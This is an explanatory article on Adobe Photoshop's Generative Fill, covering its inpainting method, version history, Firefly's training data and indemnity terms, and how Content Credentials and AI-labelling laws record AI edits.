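# Photoshop Generative Fill: Adobe Firefly inpainting and the debate over photo authenticity

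## How Generative Fill replaces part of a photograph

Adobe Photoshop is an image-editing program that has been sold since 1990 and has been the standard tool for retouching photographs for most of that time. With its Generative Fill feature, the user selects part of a picture and types a short description or leaves the box empty, and Photoshop replaces the selection with pixels from a generative AI model. Adobe released the feature as a public beta on 23 May 2023 and as a regular part of the program on 13 September 2023. At launch it ran on Firefly, Adobe's family of generative models. Because a good fill can pass for part of the original photograph, the feature has drawn Adobe into a dispute about what a photograph can still be used to prove and how a file should record that AI changed it.

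People replaced parts of photographs long before Generative Fill. The manual method in Photoshop is cloning, in which the retoucher picks a source point, such as a patch of clear sky, and paints copies of it over a bird or a power line. This is slow, and careless cloning can leave visible repeats, such as the same cloud twice. In 2010 Adobe added Content-Aware Fill, which finds the source material automatically. Photoshop searches the rest of the picture for small patches that fit the edges of the hole and stitches them together. The user can adjust which parts of the picture it samples.

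Cloning and Content-Aware Fill both reuse what the camera recorded. Either can cover a dustbin with lawn if there is more lawn elsewhere in the frame, but neither can put a pond there unless the photograph already contains one. Generative Fill can add the pond because a model generates the new pixels. The launch example in VentureBeat's *Adobe integrates generative AI directly into Photoshop with new Firefly capabilities* was a photo of a corgi with an added puddle and floating bubbles. The day after the launch, Creative Bloq's *Photoshop's new AI Generative Fill is already blowing minds* likened the feature to Content-Aware Fill "on steroids", which fairly describes how it feels to use but is misleading about where the pixels come from.

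### One edit, step by step

The user first selects an area with any of Photoshop's selection tools. A Generative Fill button then appears in the Contextual Task Bar, a small menu that floats near the selection. In Adobe's current instructions, the user next picks a model from a list and types a prompt or leaves the prompt box blank, in which case Photoshop fills the selection to match the pixels around it. Leaving the prompt blank is a quick way to remove a selected object. *Generative Fill in Photoshop Beta* (2023), the launch-day post on Adobe's forum, also gives it as the way to extend a scene past the edge of the frame, once the user has enlarged the canvas and selected the empty strip.

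When a user presses Generate, Photoshop sends the job over the internet to Adobe's servers. Adobe describes Firefly as a family of "Adobe hosted" models and states in its Photoshop FAQ that users must be online. Photoshop therefore also has to upload some of the picture around the selection, because the model needs data about the scene to match its light and perspective. The separate Remove tool, which only takes things out, can now run on a model that the user downloads instead, according to the release notes from Adobe (2026).

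Firefly generates three variations of the fill, while a partner model (one from another company, such as Google) generates only one, according to the Photoshop instructor Colin Smith in *Photoshop, Firefly Fill and expand model. Everything that's new*. The variations appear as thumbnails in a side panel. If none is suitable, the user can change the prompt and generate again.

Photoshop puts the chosen variation on a new layer, which is like a transparent sheet over the photograph. The layer has a mask that determines which pixels it covers. The photograph underneath doesn't change, so hiding or deleting the layer brings back the original. Adobe calls this non-destructive editing. To keep the layers, the user has to save the file in Photoshop's PSD format or another layered format. A JPEG has no layers, so an exported JPEG contains the fill but not the pixels it covered. It also contains any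 label Photoshop writes into the file. Pictures on websites are nearly always flattened in this way.

### Diffusion inpainting and the blending rule

Filling a chosen region of an image so that it fits the pixels around it is called inpainting, a word from the restoration of paintings. Most recent systems do it with a diffusion model. To train one, developers take a very large number of images and spoil each of them with random noise, more or less heavily:

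noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the image is clean, at 0 it is all noise, and in between the picture is partly visible through the noise. The network's task is to estimate the noise in a noisy image. Once it does that well, it can generate a picture by running the process backwards. It starts with random pixels, estimates the noise, subtracts a little of it, and repeats this for tens of steps. A text prompt, converted into numbers, steers the estimate at every step.

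A diffusion model generates a whole image, but inpainting needs only part of one. Developers usually preserve the rest in one of two ways. In the first, the model takes a step over the full canvas, and the software then replaces everything outside the selection with the original photograph, with noise added to match that step. Because this is repeated as the image develops, the filled area tends to match its surroundings. In the second, developers train the model for inpainting from the start, giving it pictures with holes, along with the mask, and scoring it on how well it fills them. Many systems combine the two.

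At the end the software combines the model's output with the photograph by a simple rule, one pixel at a time:

result = m × generated + (1 − m) × original

*Original* is the pixel's value in the photograph, *generated* is the model's value for the same pixel, *m* is the mask's value there, and *result* is the value the viewer sees. The mask value *m* is 1 inside the selection, 0 outside it, and between 0 and 1 along a softened edge. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the photograph, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the model generates 80. The result is 80 when *m* = 1, 200 when *m* = 0, and 140 halfway along a soft edge, where *m* = 0.5. Outside the selection, the generated value has no effect on the result, however poor it is, so the rest of the photograph stays the same.

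Photoshop users can set fractional values on purpose. In *Visually Guided Text Prompts*, Wood (2023) describes how to turn a photo into an oil painting by painting the selection over the whole picture at 30% brightness, then prompting for the style. By the rule above, the example pixel would come out at 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 200 = 164. But a plain 30% blend would look like a faint painting laid over a photograph. According to Wood, the setting makes Generative Fill blend while it carries out the prompt. If so, a partial selection lets some of the original influence the generation itself, and the formula covers only the last step.

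How closely Photoshop follows the general method is partly guesswork, because Adobe does not appear to have published a technical report on Firefly's architecture. Its fact sheet describes only machine learning on large amounts of data, with prompts as inputs and content as outputs. Adobe Research, the company's research arm, lists more than ten papers related to Firefly technology but does not state which ideas ended up in the product. One of its papers, *TurboFill* (Xie, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025), addresses inpainting and the problem that standard diffusion models require too much computation. *TurboFill* takes a text-to-image diffusion model that others had already compressed to need only a few steps, and trains an add-on network, called an adapter, that turns it into an inpainting model. Adobe has not identified this as the system in Photoshop. Adobe's release notes for November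 2026 contain another hint, a fixed bug in which "soft inpainting produced garbage pixels" after use of the Remove tool. Elsewhere, soft inpainting is a common name for inpainting with fractional mask values. From this evidence, one can infer that Generative Fill likely uses diffusion inpainting with a soft mask too.

### How many new pixels a fill contains

A photograph of 6000 × 4000 pixels, an ordinary size for a modern camera, contains 24,000,000 pixels. A selection of 600 × 400, large enough to hold a face, contains 240,000 of them, or 1%. Generative Fill replaces the pixels in the selection and leaves the other 23,760,000 as the camera recorded them.

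In the 2023 beta, Firefly returned at most 1024 × 1024 pixels per fill, whatever the size of the selection, and Photoshop stretched the output to cover larger areas. This limit didn't affect small selections, but it made large ones blurry. If a user replaced the sky by selecting a quarter of the frame, 3000 × 2000 pixels, the model supplied at most 1,048,576 pixels for an area of 6,000,000. Each generated pixel had to cover almost six of the photograph's, so the new sky looked soft next to a sharp roofline.

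Users soon noticed that Generative Fill's resolution was limited. In *Maximum Resolution of Generative Fill* (2023), a forum thread from June of that year, one user had tried the beta on an image 300,000 pixels wide, with a selection of about 80,000 × 30,000 pixels. The fill's content was reasonable, but it was very blurry. Another user gave the limit as 1024 × 1024, and a third guessed that computing time on Adobe's servers probably rises with the pixel count and that Adobe would be unlikely to pay for a fill of that size. That November, f64 Academy (2023) was teaching photographers to disguise the blur with sharpening and added noise. Two years after launch, Reenfoque (2025) was still asking about the limit in *What is the max resolution for generative fill in photoshop in 2025?*, and the accepted answer came from a user whose own tests had again given 1024 × 1024.

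The present limit is 2048 × 2048 pixels. It came with a new model, Firefly Fill & Expand, in Photoshop version 27.3. Glyn Dewis' *Photoshop JANUARY 2026* (2026) dates that version to 27 January, though Adobe's FAQ still gives the old limit. The sky in the example now gets up to 4,194,304 generated pixels, about one for every 1.4 in the photograph, and most people would not notice the difference in sharpness. However, filling the entire frame is now as soft as filling a quarter of it used to be. Smith considers the new size fine for the web but still too low for high-resolution printing, and recommends enlarging the result with Generative Upscale, a separate Photoshop tool.

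### From the 2023 beta to Photoshop 2027

Adobe closed the May 2023 beta to people under 18 and users in China, accepted prompts only in English, and did not allow commercial use. The ban on commercial use was a little odd, since Adobe (2023) presented Firefly in a press release the same day as a model designed for images "safe for commercial use". Firefly was then about two months old, and testers had already made more than 100 million images and other items with it.

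Early reception was positive, and Creative Bloq reported that artists already found the feature transformative for their work. Most complaints were practical. Besides the blur, some users saw a line where an extension met the original edge of the picture, and the standard advice was to include a strip of the existing photograph in the selection. Others found that blank prompts failed or that the content filter refused harmless requests.

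Adobe (2023) began rationing computing with the general release on 13 September 2023 by introducing generative credits, which subscribers use for each generation. Paid plans included a set number of "fast" credits, and subscribers who ran out could continue at a slower speed or buy more. In the same announcement, Adobe raised the price of some subscriptions in the Americas and Europe from November, and gave the cost of generating content with AI as one of the reasons. It also reported over two billion Firefly generations up to that point, a total that includes Adobe products other than Generative Fill.

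In April 2024 Adobe showed a Photoshop beta built on a newer model, Firefly Image 3. PetaPixel's *Adobe Introduces One of Its Most Significant Photoshop Updates Ever* (2024) reported that users could now add a reference image to guide what Generative Fill produced. Image 3 stayed in service until January 2026. Adobe released Firefly Image Model 4 in April 2025 (Adobe, 2025), but that December Adobe's *Edit images with Generative Fill* did not list it among the choices for Generative Fill.

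The bigger change of 2025 was that users could choose a model from another company. Adobe had opened its Firefly app to models from Google and OpenAI in April. Adobe's *Photoshop Beta expands Generative Fill* (2025) announced two partner models for Photoshop on 25 September, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (better known as Nano Banana) and FLUX.1 Kontext [pro] from the German company Black Forest Labs. Both were added to the regular program on 28 October as part of version 27.0. Davis Brown, a designer who had worked on Generative Fill from early on, explains some of the motive in Adobe Design's *Behind the design*. Brown was spending over $45 a month on outside models and wanted to use them with Photoshop's precise controls. Brown says one of the harder design problems was making clear to users whose model they were using. The team put Adobe's models and the partners' in separate groups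 in the menu, made Firefly the default, and stored the model's name in the generative layer. The separation matters because Adobe vouches for the commercial safety of Firefly only.

Partner models also cost more. A Firefly fill takes one credit and yields three variations. After the January 2026 update, Smith listed 10 credits for Nano Banana, 20 for FLUX.2 Pro and 40 for Nano Banana Pro, each for a single image. Nano Banana Pro therefore costs 120 times as much per image as Firefly, though the comparison means little on plans that include unlimited Firefly generations. Fstoppers' *Photoshop Generative Fill Update* notes that credits are not refunded for a bad result.

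Whether the extra credits improve the results is a matter of taste, but Smith's tests give some idea of how weak Firefly had been. Smith gave Firefly Image 3 and the new Fill & Expand model the same prompts. The older model produced a standing figure that looked like a cartoon and a jungle explorer who looked like a video game character. Its hand had five fingers but could have been a drawing, and its street was full of distorted cars. The new model did better on all of these, and clearly better on people, but Smith still ranked it behind the partner models. The tests are one instructor's pictures, judged by eye, and they required the models to create a subject from scratch, which is harder than patching a wall or extending a lawn.

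On 28 April, Thacker (2026) reported in *Adobe releases Photoshop 27.6* that Generative Fill could now run on Firefly Image 5, a model that takes instructions ("open the eyes") where older ones needed a description of the finished content. By late August, Adobe had combined such instructions with masks. Subramaniam (2026), in *New Photoshop innovations bring you more choice and control*, promises that users no longer have to mark every edit area precisely and that everything outside the mask remains untouched. Adobe's current list of models has Fill & Expand, Image 5 and the original Firefly Image 1, but no longer includes Image 3 or Gemini 2.5, the first model in the partner programme. Someone who wants to repeat an edit from 2025 may therefore find that the model they used is no longer available.

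Adobe (2026) announced the latest major release, version 28.0 of 10 November 2026, at its MAX conference. The release is called Photoshop 2027, as in *What's New in Photoshop 2027?* (Smith, 2026). Generative Fill changed little, but the new features around it rely less on a boundary that the user draws. The Remove tool now also removes an object's shadow, reflection or ripples, which may lie well outside the area the user brushed over. Prompt to Edit applies a typed instruction to the entire picture without a selection. In the blending rule, *m* is then 1 everywhere, so any pixel in the visible result may come from the model.

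## Firefly's training data and the "commercially safe" claim

Adobe has advertised Firefly as safe for commercial use since the 2023 beta. The claim can mean that Adobe had the rights to the images it trained the model on, that the model's pictures are unlikely to infringe anyone's rights, or that Adobe will pay if someone sues a customer over one of those pictures. Adobe tends to treat these as the same claim. Its *Commercially safe creative AI* presents the choice of training images as the way to keep Firefly from generating infringing content. In Adobe's *Create with confidence*, Dana Rao, as the company's general counsel, promised to cover infringing output "because we know where we got it". But a model trained only on licensed photographs can still draw a trademarked logo, and a company can agree to pay for lawsuits over a model regardless of its training data.

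### Where the training images came from

Adobe trained the first commercial Firefly model on Adobe Stock images, openly licensed content and public-domain content whose copyright had expired, according to Adobe's FAQ for Stock contributors (2026). Adobe Stock is the company's marketplace for photographs and illustrations, where contributors earn a share of each sale. By contrast, the well-known image generators DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had all been trained on pictures from the public web, including copyrighted ones, as VentureBeat noted in June 2023.

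Adobe has published more detail about a later model, Firefly Image 5, which Photoshop users can now choose for Generative Fill. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to summarise their training data, and Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) reports that Adobe used more than a billion images for this model. Some were licensed from rightsholders, and others came from OpenImages v7, a large public dataset of permissively licensed pictures. Adobe also used synthetic images from its own models, as well as private datasets from other third parties, a category that includes data brokers. It did not name those suppliers.

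Some of the pictures came from websites, although Adobe promises that it does not "mine content from the web" to train Firefly. Adobe says it ran no crawler. It searched Flickr and other selected sites for images in the public domain or under CC0, a licence by which owners give up their copyright. The promise holds if mining means automated bulk collection. But a CC0 tag on Flickr is valid only if the uploader had the right to apply it, and outsiders can't check this because the summary doesn't list individual images.

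### What Stock contributors agreed to

Adobe's rights to Stock images come from its contract with contributors. Under the April 2018 version (Adobe, 2018), contributors grant a perpetual, royalty-free licence to use and modify their work for purposes including "developing new features and services". Nothing in the contract concerns AI training. Adobe treats Firefly as one of the new services, and it kept the phrase in the June 2024 version (Adobe, 2024), more than a year after Firefly appeared. Contributors can take their pictures down, but under the 2018 terms the licence remains in force. As of September 2026, Adobe still offered no way to opt out of training.

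Several contributors told VentureBeat in 2023 that training Firefly on their images was unfair even if legal. Dean Samed, who had supplied over 2,000 images, could not recall any notice about training and objected that Adobe was using contributors' work to compete with them. Rob Dobi had photographed abandoned buildings for 20 years, and with a few prompts Firefly produced pictures similar to Dobi's. The lawyers VentureBeat consulted mostly doubted that contributors had a case. Andres Guadamuz of the University of Sussex pointed out that Adobe's terms were broad. Nathaniel Bach, an entertainment lawyer, was less sure, because courts have disagreed on whether old contracts cover later technologies such as DVDs and streaming.

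At least one contributor has challenged Adobe over the clause. Gerald Carter, the founder of the stock archive Diversity Photos, asked Adobe in June 2023 to leave its pictures out of Firefly's training data, according to PetaPixel's *He Tried to Stop Adobe From Training its AI on His Photo* (2026). Adobe replied that October that the 2018 contract already gave it the right to use them. In June 2024, Carter began arbitration, a private alternative to court. The arbitrator ruled for Adobe on every claim except negligence, which concerned pictures that Adobe had put online without watermarks, where other AI companies could take them. Carter withdrew that claim over a $24,000 cost. This is Carter's account, and Adobe did not respond to PetaPixel. The ruling is also a weak precedent, since an arbitrator's award doesn't bind courts in other people's disputes and, according to Carter, the two sides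 never exchanged documents.

Adobe maintains that it owes contributors nothing extra for training, but it has paid them a yearly bonus since 13 September 2023. *Announcing bonus payment for Adobe Firefly training* (Hayward, 2023) explains that the first bonus depended on how many approved images a contributor had and how many licences those images had sold in the previous year, with more weight on the licences. Adobe pays the bonus at its discretion and has given no rate per image. Carter refused a bonus of $1,173.93 for nearly 12,000 images, or about ten cents each. Carter adds in a petition, *Adobe Used Creator Work to Train AI Without Consent*, that Adobe later suggested $5,000 and then $30,000. Adobe paid the fourth bonus on 17 September 2026 and lowered the minimum withdrawal for recipients from $25 to $1 for three months, so many of the bonuses are presumably small.

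### AI-generated pictures in the training set

On 12 April 2024, Bloomberg Government's *Adobe's 'Ethical' AI Firefly Used Rivals' AI Images for Training* (2024) reported that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on images from competing generators. Adobe put the share at about 5% of the training images, according to The Star's reprint of the full story, *Adobe's 'ethical' Firefly AI was trained on Midjourney images* (2024). The AI-generated images came from Adobe Stock, which began formally accepting such work in late 2022. By April 2024, Adobe Stock held about 57 million of them, 14% of its collection. Contributors had to tag the images as AI-generated but did not have to name the tool, so Adobe may not know how many came from Midjourney, though some very likely did. Brian Penny had uploaded thousands of AI images, mostly made with Midjourney, and was surprised to receive a Firefly bonus.

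Adobe had disclosed the practice in its Discord chat groups for Stock contributors and Firefly users, but its staff there had first said the opposite. In June 2023 Raúl Cerón, who worked with the Stock community, wrote that the training data for the commercial version would exclude AI-generated content. After the September release, his colleague Mat Hayward wrote that Adobe had included it because it "enhances our dataset training model". Employees told Bloomberg anonymously that staff had disagreed about the practice since Firefly's early days. Meanwhile, Adobe's public presentations continued to contrast Firefly with models built on scraped data.

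Adobe replied that the AI-generated images were a very small subset and that its moderation process checks every Stock submission for trademarks, recognisable characters and logos, and references to artists' names. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor who works on copyright and advertising, thought that training on AI images probably did not make Firefly less commercially safe, but that it did undermine the idea that Firefly was unique among its competitors.

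Adobe trained Firefly on some Midjourney images. It had a licence from the person who uploaded each one, but Midjourney had learned to make them from other people's work without a licence. A company that chose Firefly to avoid lawsuits lost little from this news, while an illustrator who chose it on principle had more reason to feel misled. The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated* also points out that Midjourney's terms forbid using its images to train AI models, which leaves a question about the uploaders' licence to Adobe.

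Adobe still seems to train Firefly on AI-generated content. Its 2026 bonus covers AI-generated Stock content that it considered for training in the year to 2 June 2026. The EU summary for Image 5 does not show how much of this content was used to train the model. The summary's section on synthetic data covers only images that Adobe made or commissioned, so a contributor's Midjourney picture would presumably be counted as ordinary licensed material.

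### How a licensed model can still infringe

Licensed training data lowers the risk of infringement, because copyright law mainly restricts copying and a model is much less likely to reproduce a photograph it was never trained on. Adobe describes further safeguards before training, at the prompt, during generation and at the output. These include moderating stock images before training, refusing prompts that ask for something protected, and withholding finished pictures that fail a check. Adobe does not appear to have published how often these checks fail.

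Adobe's safeguards can fail in several ways. Moderators who check hundreds of millions of pictures will miss some, such as a photograph that the uploader did not own or a street scene with a cartoon character on a child's T-shirt. Contributors promise in their contract that they own the rights to their work, so Adobe can pursue them if they don't, but this doesn't remove the character from the training data. A user can also describe a character without naming it. With Generative Fill, the user supplies a picture as well, so someone who extends the edges of another photographer's work may infringe copyright even if Adobe licensed all its training data. Trademark and publicity claims can succeed without any copying from the training set, since a confusing logo or a recognisable face may be enough.

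In its generative AI terms effective 23 April 2026, Adobe (2026) disclaims any implied warranty that output will not violate someone's rights. Such disclaimers are standard in software contracts, but under these terms an ordinary subscriber has no warranty that a fill is safe to publish.

### Who gets legal cover

In June 2023, Adobe announced an indemnity for Firefly's business customers. An indemnity is a promise to take over someone's legal defence and pay the damages. Adobe's was considerably narrower than the "full indemnification" that Claude Alexandre, an Adobe vice president, described to Fast Company Middle East at the time.

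Under the April 2026 terms, Adobe's indemnity is available only to Creative Cloud for teams or Creative Cloud for enterprise customers who have bought a Pro Plus or Edition 4 plan that includes it, so photographers with individual subscriptions are not covered. Adobe will defend eligible customers against claims that a Firefly output directly infringes copyright, trademark, publicity or privacy rights. The product description from Adobe (2024) includes Generative Fill but excludes beta features and anything that the interface marks as running on a non-Adobe model. Adobe limits its total liability to US$10,000 per output or claim. Statutory damages in the United States can reach $30,000 for each infringed work, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so a customer who lost in court could still face a large bill.

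The exclusions matter more for Generative Fill than for a tool that makes whole images. Suppose an agency on an eligible plan uses Firefly to put a cartoon animal on a T-shirt in an advertising photo, and the owner of a similar character sues. If the prompt was only "a cartoon animal", Adobe should defend the agency. Adobe owes nothing if the agency was trying to imitate the character, because Adobe's terms forbid that. It also owes nothing if the animal was already in the agency's photo and would have infringed by itself, or if the claim arises from changes a retoucher later made to the fill, even in Photoshop.

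Adobe also excludes claims that arise from "any combination of an Output with any other materials". A sensible reading is that Adobe covers claims about a character that Firefly drew but not claims about the composition as a whole, though a cautious customer would want this in writing. Taken literally, the exclusion could apply to almost every fill, because the tool combines new pixels with an existing photograph. That would leave the cover close to worthless for Generative Fill, which Adobe lists as a covered feature and describes as adding content to a picture that the user supplies.

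Larger customers may have different terms. Adobe's *PSLT* (2025), the enterprise contract for Adobe Express with Firefly, also covers patents and has no $10,000 limit of its own, but its exclusions are nearly the same.

### Fills from partner models

Adobe's account of the licensed images used to train Firefly doesn't apply to fills from partner models. Creative Bloq's *Adobe claims its AI tools are 'commercially safe'* argued that adding partner models to the Firefly app seemed to undermine the promise of commercial safety. Adobe limits the claim to "Firefly generative AI models" and does not make it for Photoshop. In its April 2026 terms, Adobe places partner models under its rules for third-party software and describes them as provided "solely as a convenience".

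Photoshop users have to notice the difference in the model menu. The Firefly app has also displayed a "Commercially safe" label on some images. In January 2026, a user asked in *Commercially safe vs. Content Credetials* (2026) why the label had disappeared after an image's background was changed in Firefly, and whether the edited image could still be used commercially. The accepted answer was that all Firefly models are commercially safe, but it did not explain why the label was missing. The edited image did have the mark for Content Credentials, the signed edit records that are the other part of Adobe's case for trust, but that mark has nothing to do with copyright.

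Since 8 May 2026, some fills made with partner models have also had legal cover. Adobe (2026) lists image and video models from Google and OpenAI, but covers them only on certain enterprise plans and excludes preview versions. Black Forest Labs, the maker of FLUX, is not on the list. Adobe's *PSLT* (2026) covers formal legal proceedings alleging that unmodified output infringes patents, copyright or similar rights, or misappropriates a trade secret. It excludes trademark claims over use in commerce and any output that the customer should have known was likely to infringe.

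Rao said Adobe could stand behind Firefly because it knew where the images came from. Adobe now also covers some output from Google's and OpenAI's models, whose training data it did not assemble. This indemnity is narrow, and it is closer to insurance than to evidence about the training data.

### Lawsuits over Firefly and over Adobe's text models

As of December 2026, no copyright owner appears to have sued Adobe for infringement over the images used to train Firefly. In the nearest case, Carter's, Adobe petitioned a court in November 2025 to confirm the arbitration award, and Carter has asked the court to throw it out. The lack of lawsuits is mild evidence in Adobe's favour, since owners of scraped pictures have sued several of its competitors. The evidence is only mild because owners who suspect Adobe used their pictures have no list of training images to search.

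Authors have sued Adobe over a different product, SlimLM, a series of small language models for working with documents on phones. Elizabeth Lyon filed the first proposed class action on 16 December 2025 and Arthur Kleiner the second on 9 February 2026, according to SEIU Pension Plan Master Trust's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026). The dispute is about SlimPajama, a text dataset that allegedly contains Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. In a third suit, *Tanzer v Adobe Inc* (2026), the plaintiff argues that Adobe knows it should have paid authors because it pays the creators of Firefly's training images.

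Shareholders have connected the two products in a suit filed on 16 June 2026. Daily Journal's *Adobe hit with derivative suit over AI training claims* (2026) reported their allegation that Adobe's executives misled investors by claiming to train its AI models on licensed and public-domain content. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Adobe Shareholder Suit Targets Firefly's "Commercially Safe" AI Claims as Securities Fraud* says the suit targets the "commercially safe" statements about Firefly, but the dataset the article names is again SlimPajama. SlimPajama contains only text, so proof that Adobe used it would not show that Firefly learned from unlicensed images.

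## How Content Credentials record an AI edit

Anyone who opens a layered Photoshop file can see which part of a photograph came from Generative Fill, but exporting it as a JPEG discards that information. Content Credentials are meant to keep some of it. They are signed records, usually stored inside the image file, of where a picture came from and what people did to it. The format is an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Adobe had started a related industry group, the Content Authenticity Initiative, with Twitter and The New York Times Company in 2019.

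### What a manifest contains

The standard calls each signed record a manifest. It consists mostly of assertions, which are separate statements about the file. For an edited photograph, the most useful assertion is usually the list of actions, such as opening a file, cropping it or adjusting its colours. Another describes the "ingredients", the earlier files used to make the picture, whose manifests can be carried into the new file. A file may therefore contain several manifests, with the newest describing its present state.

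An action can include a digital source type, which is a code for how the content was made. The codes come from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. A wholly generated image has the code *trainedAlgorithmicMedia*. A photograph with generated parts has *compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia*, for which the IPTC gives inpainting as an example. This second code applies both to a street scene with a generated crowd and to a genuine news photograph from which someone removed a speck of dust with a generative tool.

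Another assertion links the manifest to the picture with a hash, a short value that software computes from the bytes of the file. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit hash however large the file is, and changing a single byte of the file produces a different hash. The software skips the bytes that hold the manifest, because otherwise adding the manifest would change the hash.

The last two parts are the claim, which lists a hash of each assertion, and the claim's signature. The signer creates the signature with a private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

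Suppose someone paints a lamp post out of a signed photograph. The file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. The forger can insert the new hash, but the assertion containing it no longer matches the claim. If the forger corrects the claim as well, the signature fails. The forger could sign everything again with another key, but the certificate would identify a different signer, and a checking tool can flag that signer as untrusted. Deleting the manifest is much easier and leaves an ordinary JPEG with no Content Credentials.

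### One photograph, from the fill to the inspection tool

A photographer might use Generative Fill to replace a 600 × 400 pixel area of a 24-megapixel photograph from a camera that doesn't write Content Credentials. When the photographer exports the result as a JPEG, Photoshop attaches a manifest to the file. According to Adobe, the manifest may include the app and AI model used, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether AI generated the whole picture or only modified it.

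Anyone with the file can then upload it to Adobe's Inspect page, which reads the manifest and checks it against the file. It should show that someone modified the picture with generative AI in Photoshop. If the photographer later combines the JPEG with other pictures, the new file gets its own record and keeps the history of each source, according to Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency*.

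Firefly generated only 1% of the pixels in this photograph, but replacing the sky could produce much the same record, because Adobe's list of recorded details doesn't include the size or position of an edit. The C2PA standard does let software describe the region that an action changed. An editor with that information could find the fill and judge whether it mattered.

A valid manifest proves that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that the file has not changed since. The rest of the manifest is only as reliable as the signer. Adobe has little reason to invent generative edits, so its record of one is good evidence that the edit took place. The record is much weaker evidence that the picture was not altered in other ways, because someone could have edited it beforehand in a program that keeps no records.

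The signature also does not prove that the scene was real, even if it comes from a camera. A camera can sign an accurate photograph of a staged event or of a picture on a screen. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its authenticity service after the photographer Adam Horshack used the multiple-exposure mode of a Nikon Z6III to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon then revoked the certificates it had issued.

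### The optional history and the automatic label

Photoshop now has two kinds of record. The older one is an editing history, which Photoshop keeps only if the user turns on Content Credentials in the settings. It suits photographers who want to show how they edited a photo, but it does little to expose anyone who wants to hide an AI edit, because that person can leave it off.

The newer kind of Content Credentials is automatic, and users can't turn it off. Adobe introduced it across its apps in August 2026 for content that people generate or edit with generative AI, including supported models from other companies. Adobe says that traditional AI features don't trigger it and that it adds no visible mark to the picture. Social networks and other sites decide whether to show their users a label.

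In *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) reports testing exports from Photoshop 2027 after using Generative Fill. Every exported JPEG, PNG and WebP contained the AI record, even with both credential settings at "None". Photoshop displayed a warning only at export. A BMP file lacked the record because that format has nowhere to store it. This is one person's test of one tool, but it agrees with Adobe's description.

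Users disagree about other cases. On Adobe's forum, Brinsa found one expert who said that Photoshop adds the record after any generative use, even if the user has deleted the AI content. Another user was able to decline the record in version 27.8 after using generative AI to remove an object. In November a professional photographer complained there that Instagram was labelling clients' photos as AI-generated, although they came straight from camera files. Photoshop 2026 had reported on export that an AI-generated image was used. If the photographer is right, this record was false, which is a more serious fault than a true record that readers misunderstand.

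Adobe's Lightroom photo editor also labels AI edits automatically. A user complained that the AI label remained after an edit with Generative Remove, even though Content Credentials were off. A forum moderator replied that this was by design and suggested the non-generative Heal tool for small retouches, according to anoni.net's *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026).

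### What the California and EU laws require

Adobe attributes the automatic layer to new laws, naming the California AI Transparency Act and the EU AI Act. An amendment delayed the California act's effective date from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026. The act applies to generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users and requires a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio that their systems create. Where feasible, the disclosure must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. Adobe's list of recorded details closely matches these requirements.

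Article 50 of the EU AI Act also applies from 2 August 2026, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed more time for systems already on the market. The article requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect that it is artificially generated or manipulated. It exempts AI that performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the user's material or its meaning.

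Adobe tells users that the laws don't allow it to offer an off switch "for qualifying content". That is a fair reading for a fill that adds a person to a photograph, but less clearly so for the removal of a dust speck, which the European exception seems to fit quite well. It is arguable whether the Californian act covers a retouched photograph, because it requires the disclosure in content that the AI system "created", but the details to record include the system that "created or altered" it. Adobe operates in both places and has an obvious reason to label everything, since an unnecessary label carries less legal risk for it than a missing one, and any harm from the unnecessary label falls mostly on the photographer.

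### How records get lost

Adobe's metadata lasts only as long as every program that handles the file preserves it, though Adobe calls it "durable". A screenshot is a new file without the old manifest. Many websites compress uploaded pictures and delete their metadata to save space or protect privacy. Even if a site kept the manifest, compression would change the file's bytes, so the hash would no longer match unless the site signed a new record. The C2PA standard's partial remedy is an invisible watermark in the pixels that can lead a checking tool to a copy of the record stored online.

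The Washington Post tested what happens to such records by uploading an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight large platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The result doesn't show whether the other platforms deleted the record or ignored it.

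Brinsa got mixed results with still images on LinkedIn, which promises to show an icon on any picture that has Content Credentials. When Brinsa uploaded a photograph that Photoshop had exported with its AI record, the icon appeared in the draft post but not in the published one. An image made entirely in Firefly kept its icon. Two pictures are too few to explain the difference.

The Californian amendment also requires large platforms, from 1 January 2027, to check for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards and let users see it. They must not knowingly strip this data where keeping it is technically feasible. If platforms comply, fewer records will be lost, and more people will see the labels that photographers are complaining about.

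### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In 2024 Meta began labeling Facebook and Instagram pictures "Made with AI" if their metadata contained signs of AI use. Photographers soon found the label on camera photos they had only retouched. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, told TechCrunch that Instagram had added it to an old photograph of a basketball game. He suspected that Adobe's cropping tool had triggered it.

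The metadata could distinguish a generated image from a retouched photograph, but Meta labeled both "Made with AI". A reader who saw that label under a news photograph could reasonably conclude that the event had never happened. After photographers complained, Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July 2024, as Brinsa recounts. Two months later, it moved the label into a menu for images edited with AI, but kept it visible on those it detected as wholly generated.

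This change reduced the harm to photographers, but it also gave the less visible treatment to a generated figure in a real street scene. A platform has no good way to avoid both errors when it knows only that someone edited a photograph with AI.

### The New York Times and Photoshop 2027

In November 2026 The New York Times emailed its freelance photographers, telling them not to use Photoshop 2027 on assignments for the paper. The email came from Meaghan Looram, the director of photography, and Josh Haner, one of the photo department's deputies. The Verge and PetaPixel reported it on 24 November, and a Times spokesperson, Graham James, confirmed it to both. The restriction covers version 28.0.0 and later updates, at least for now, but photographers can still use earlier versions.

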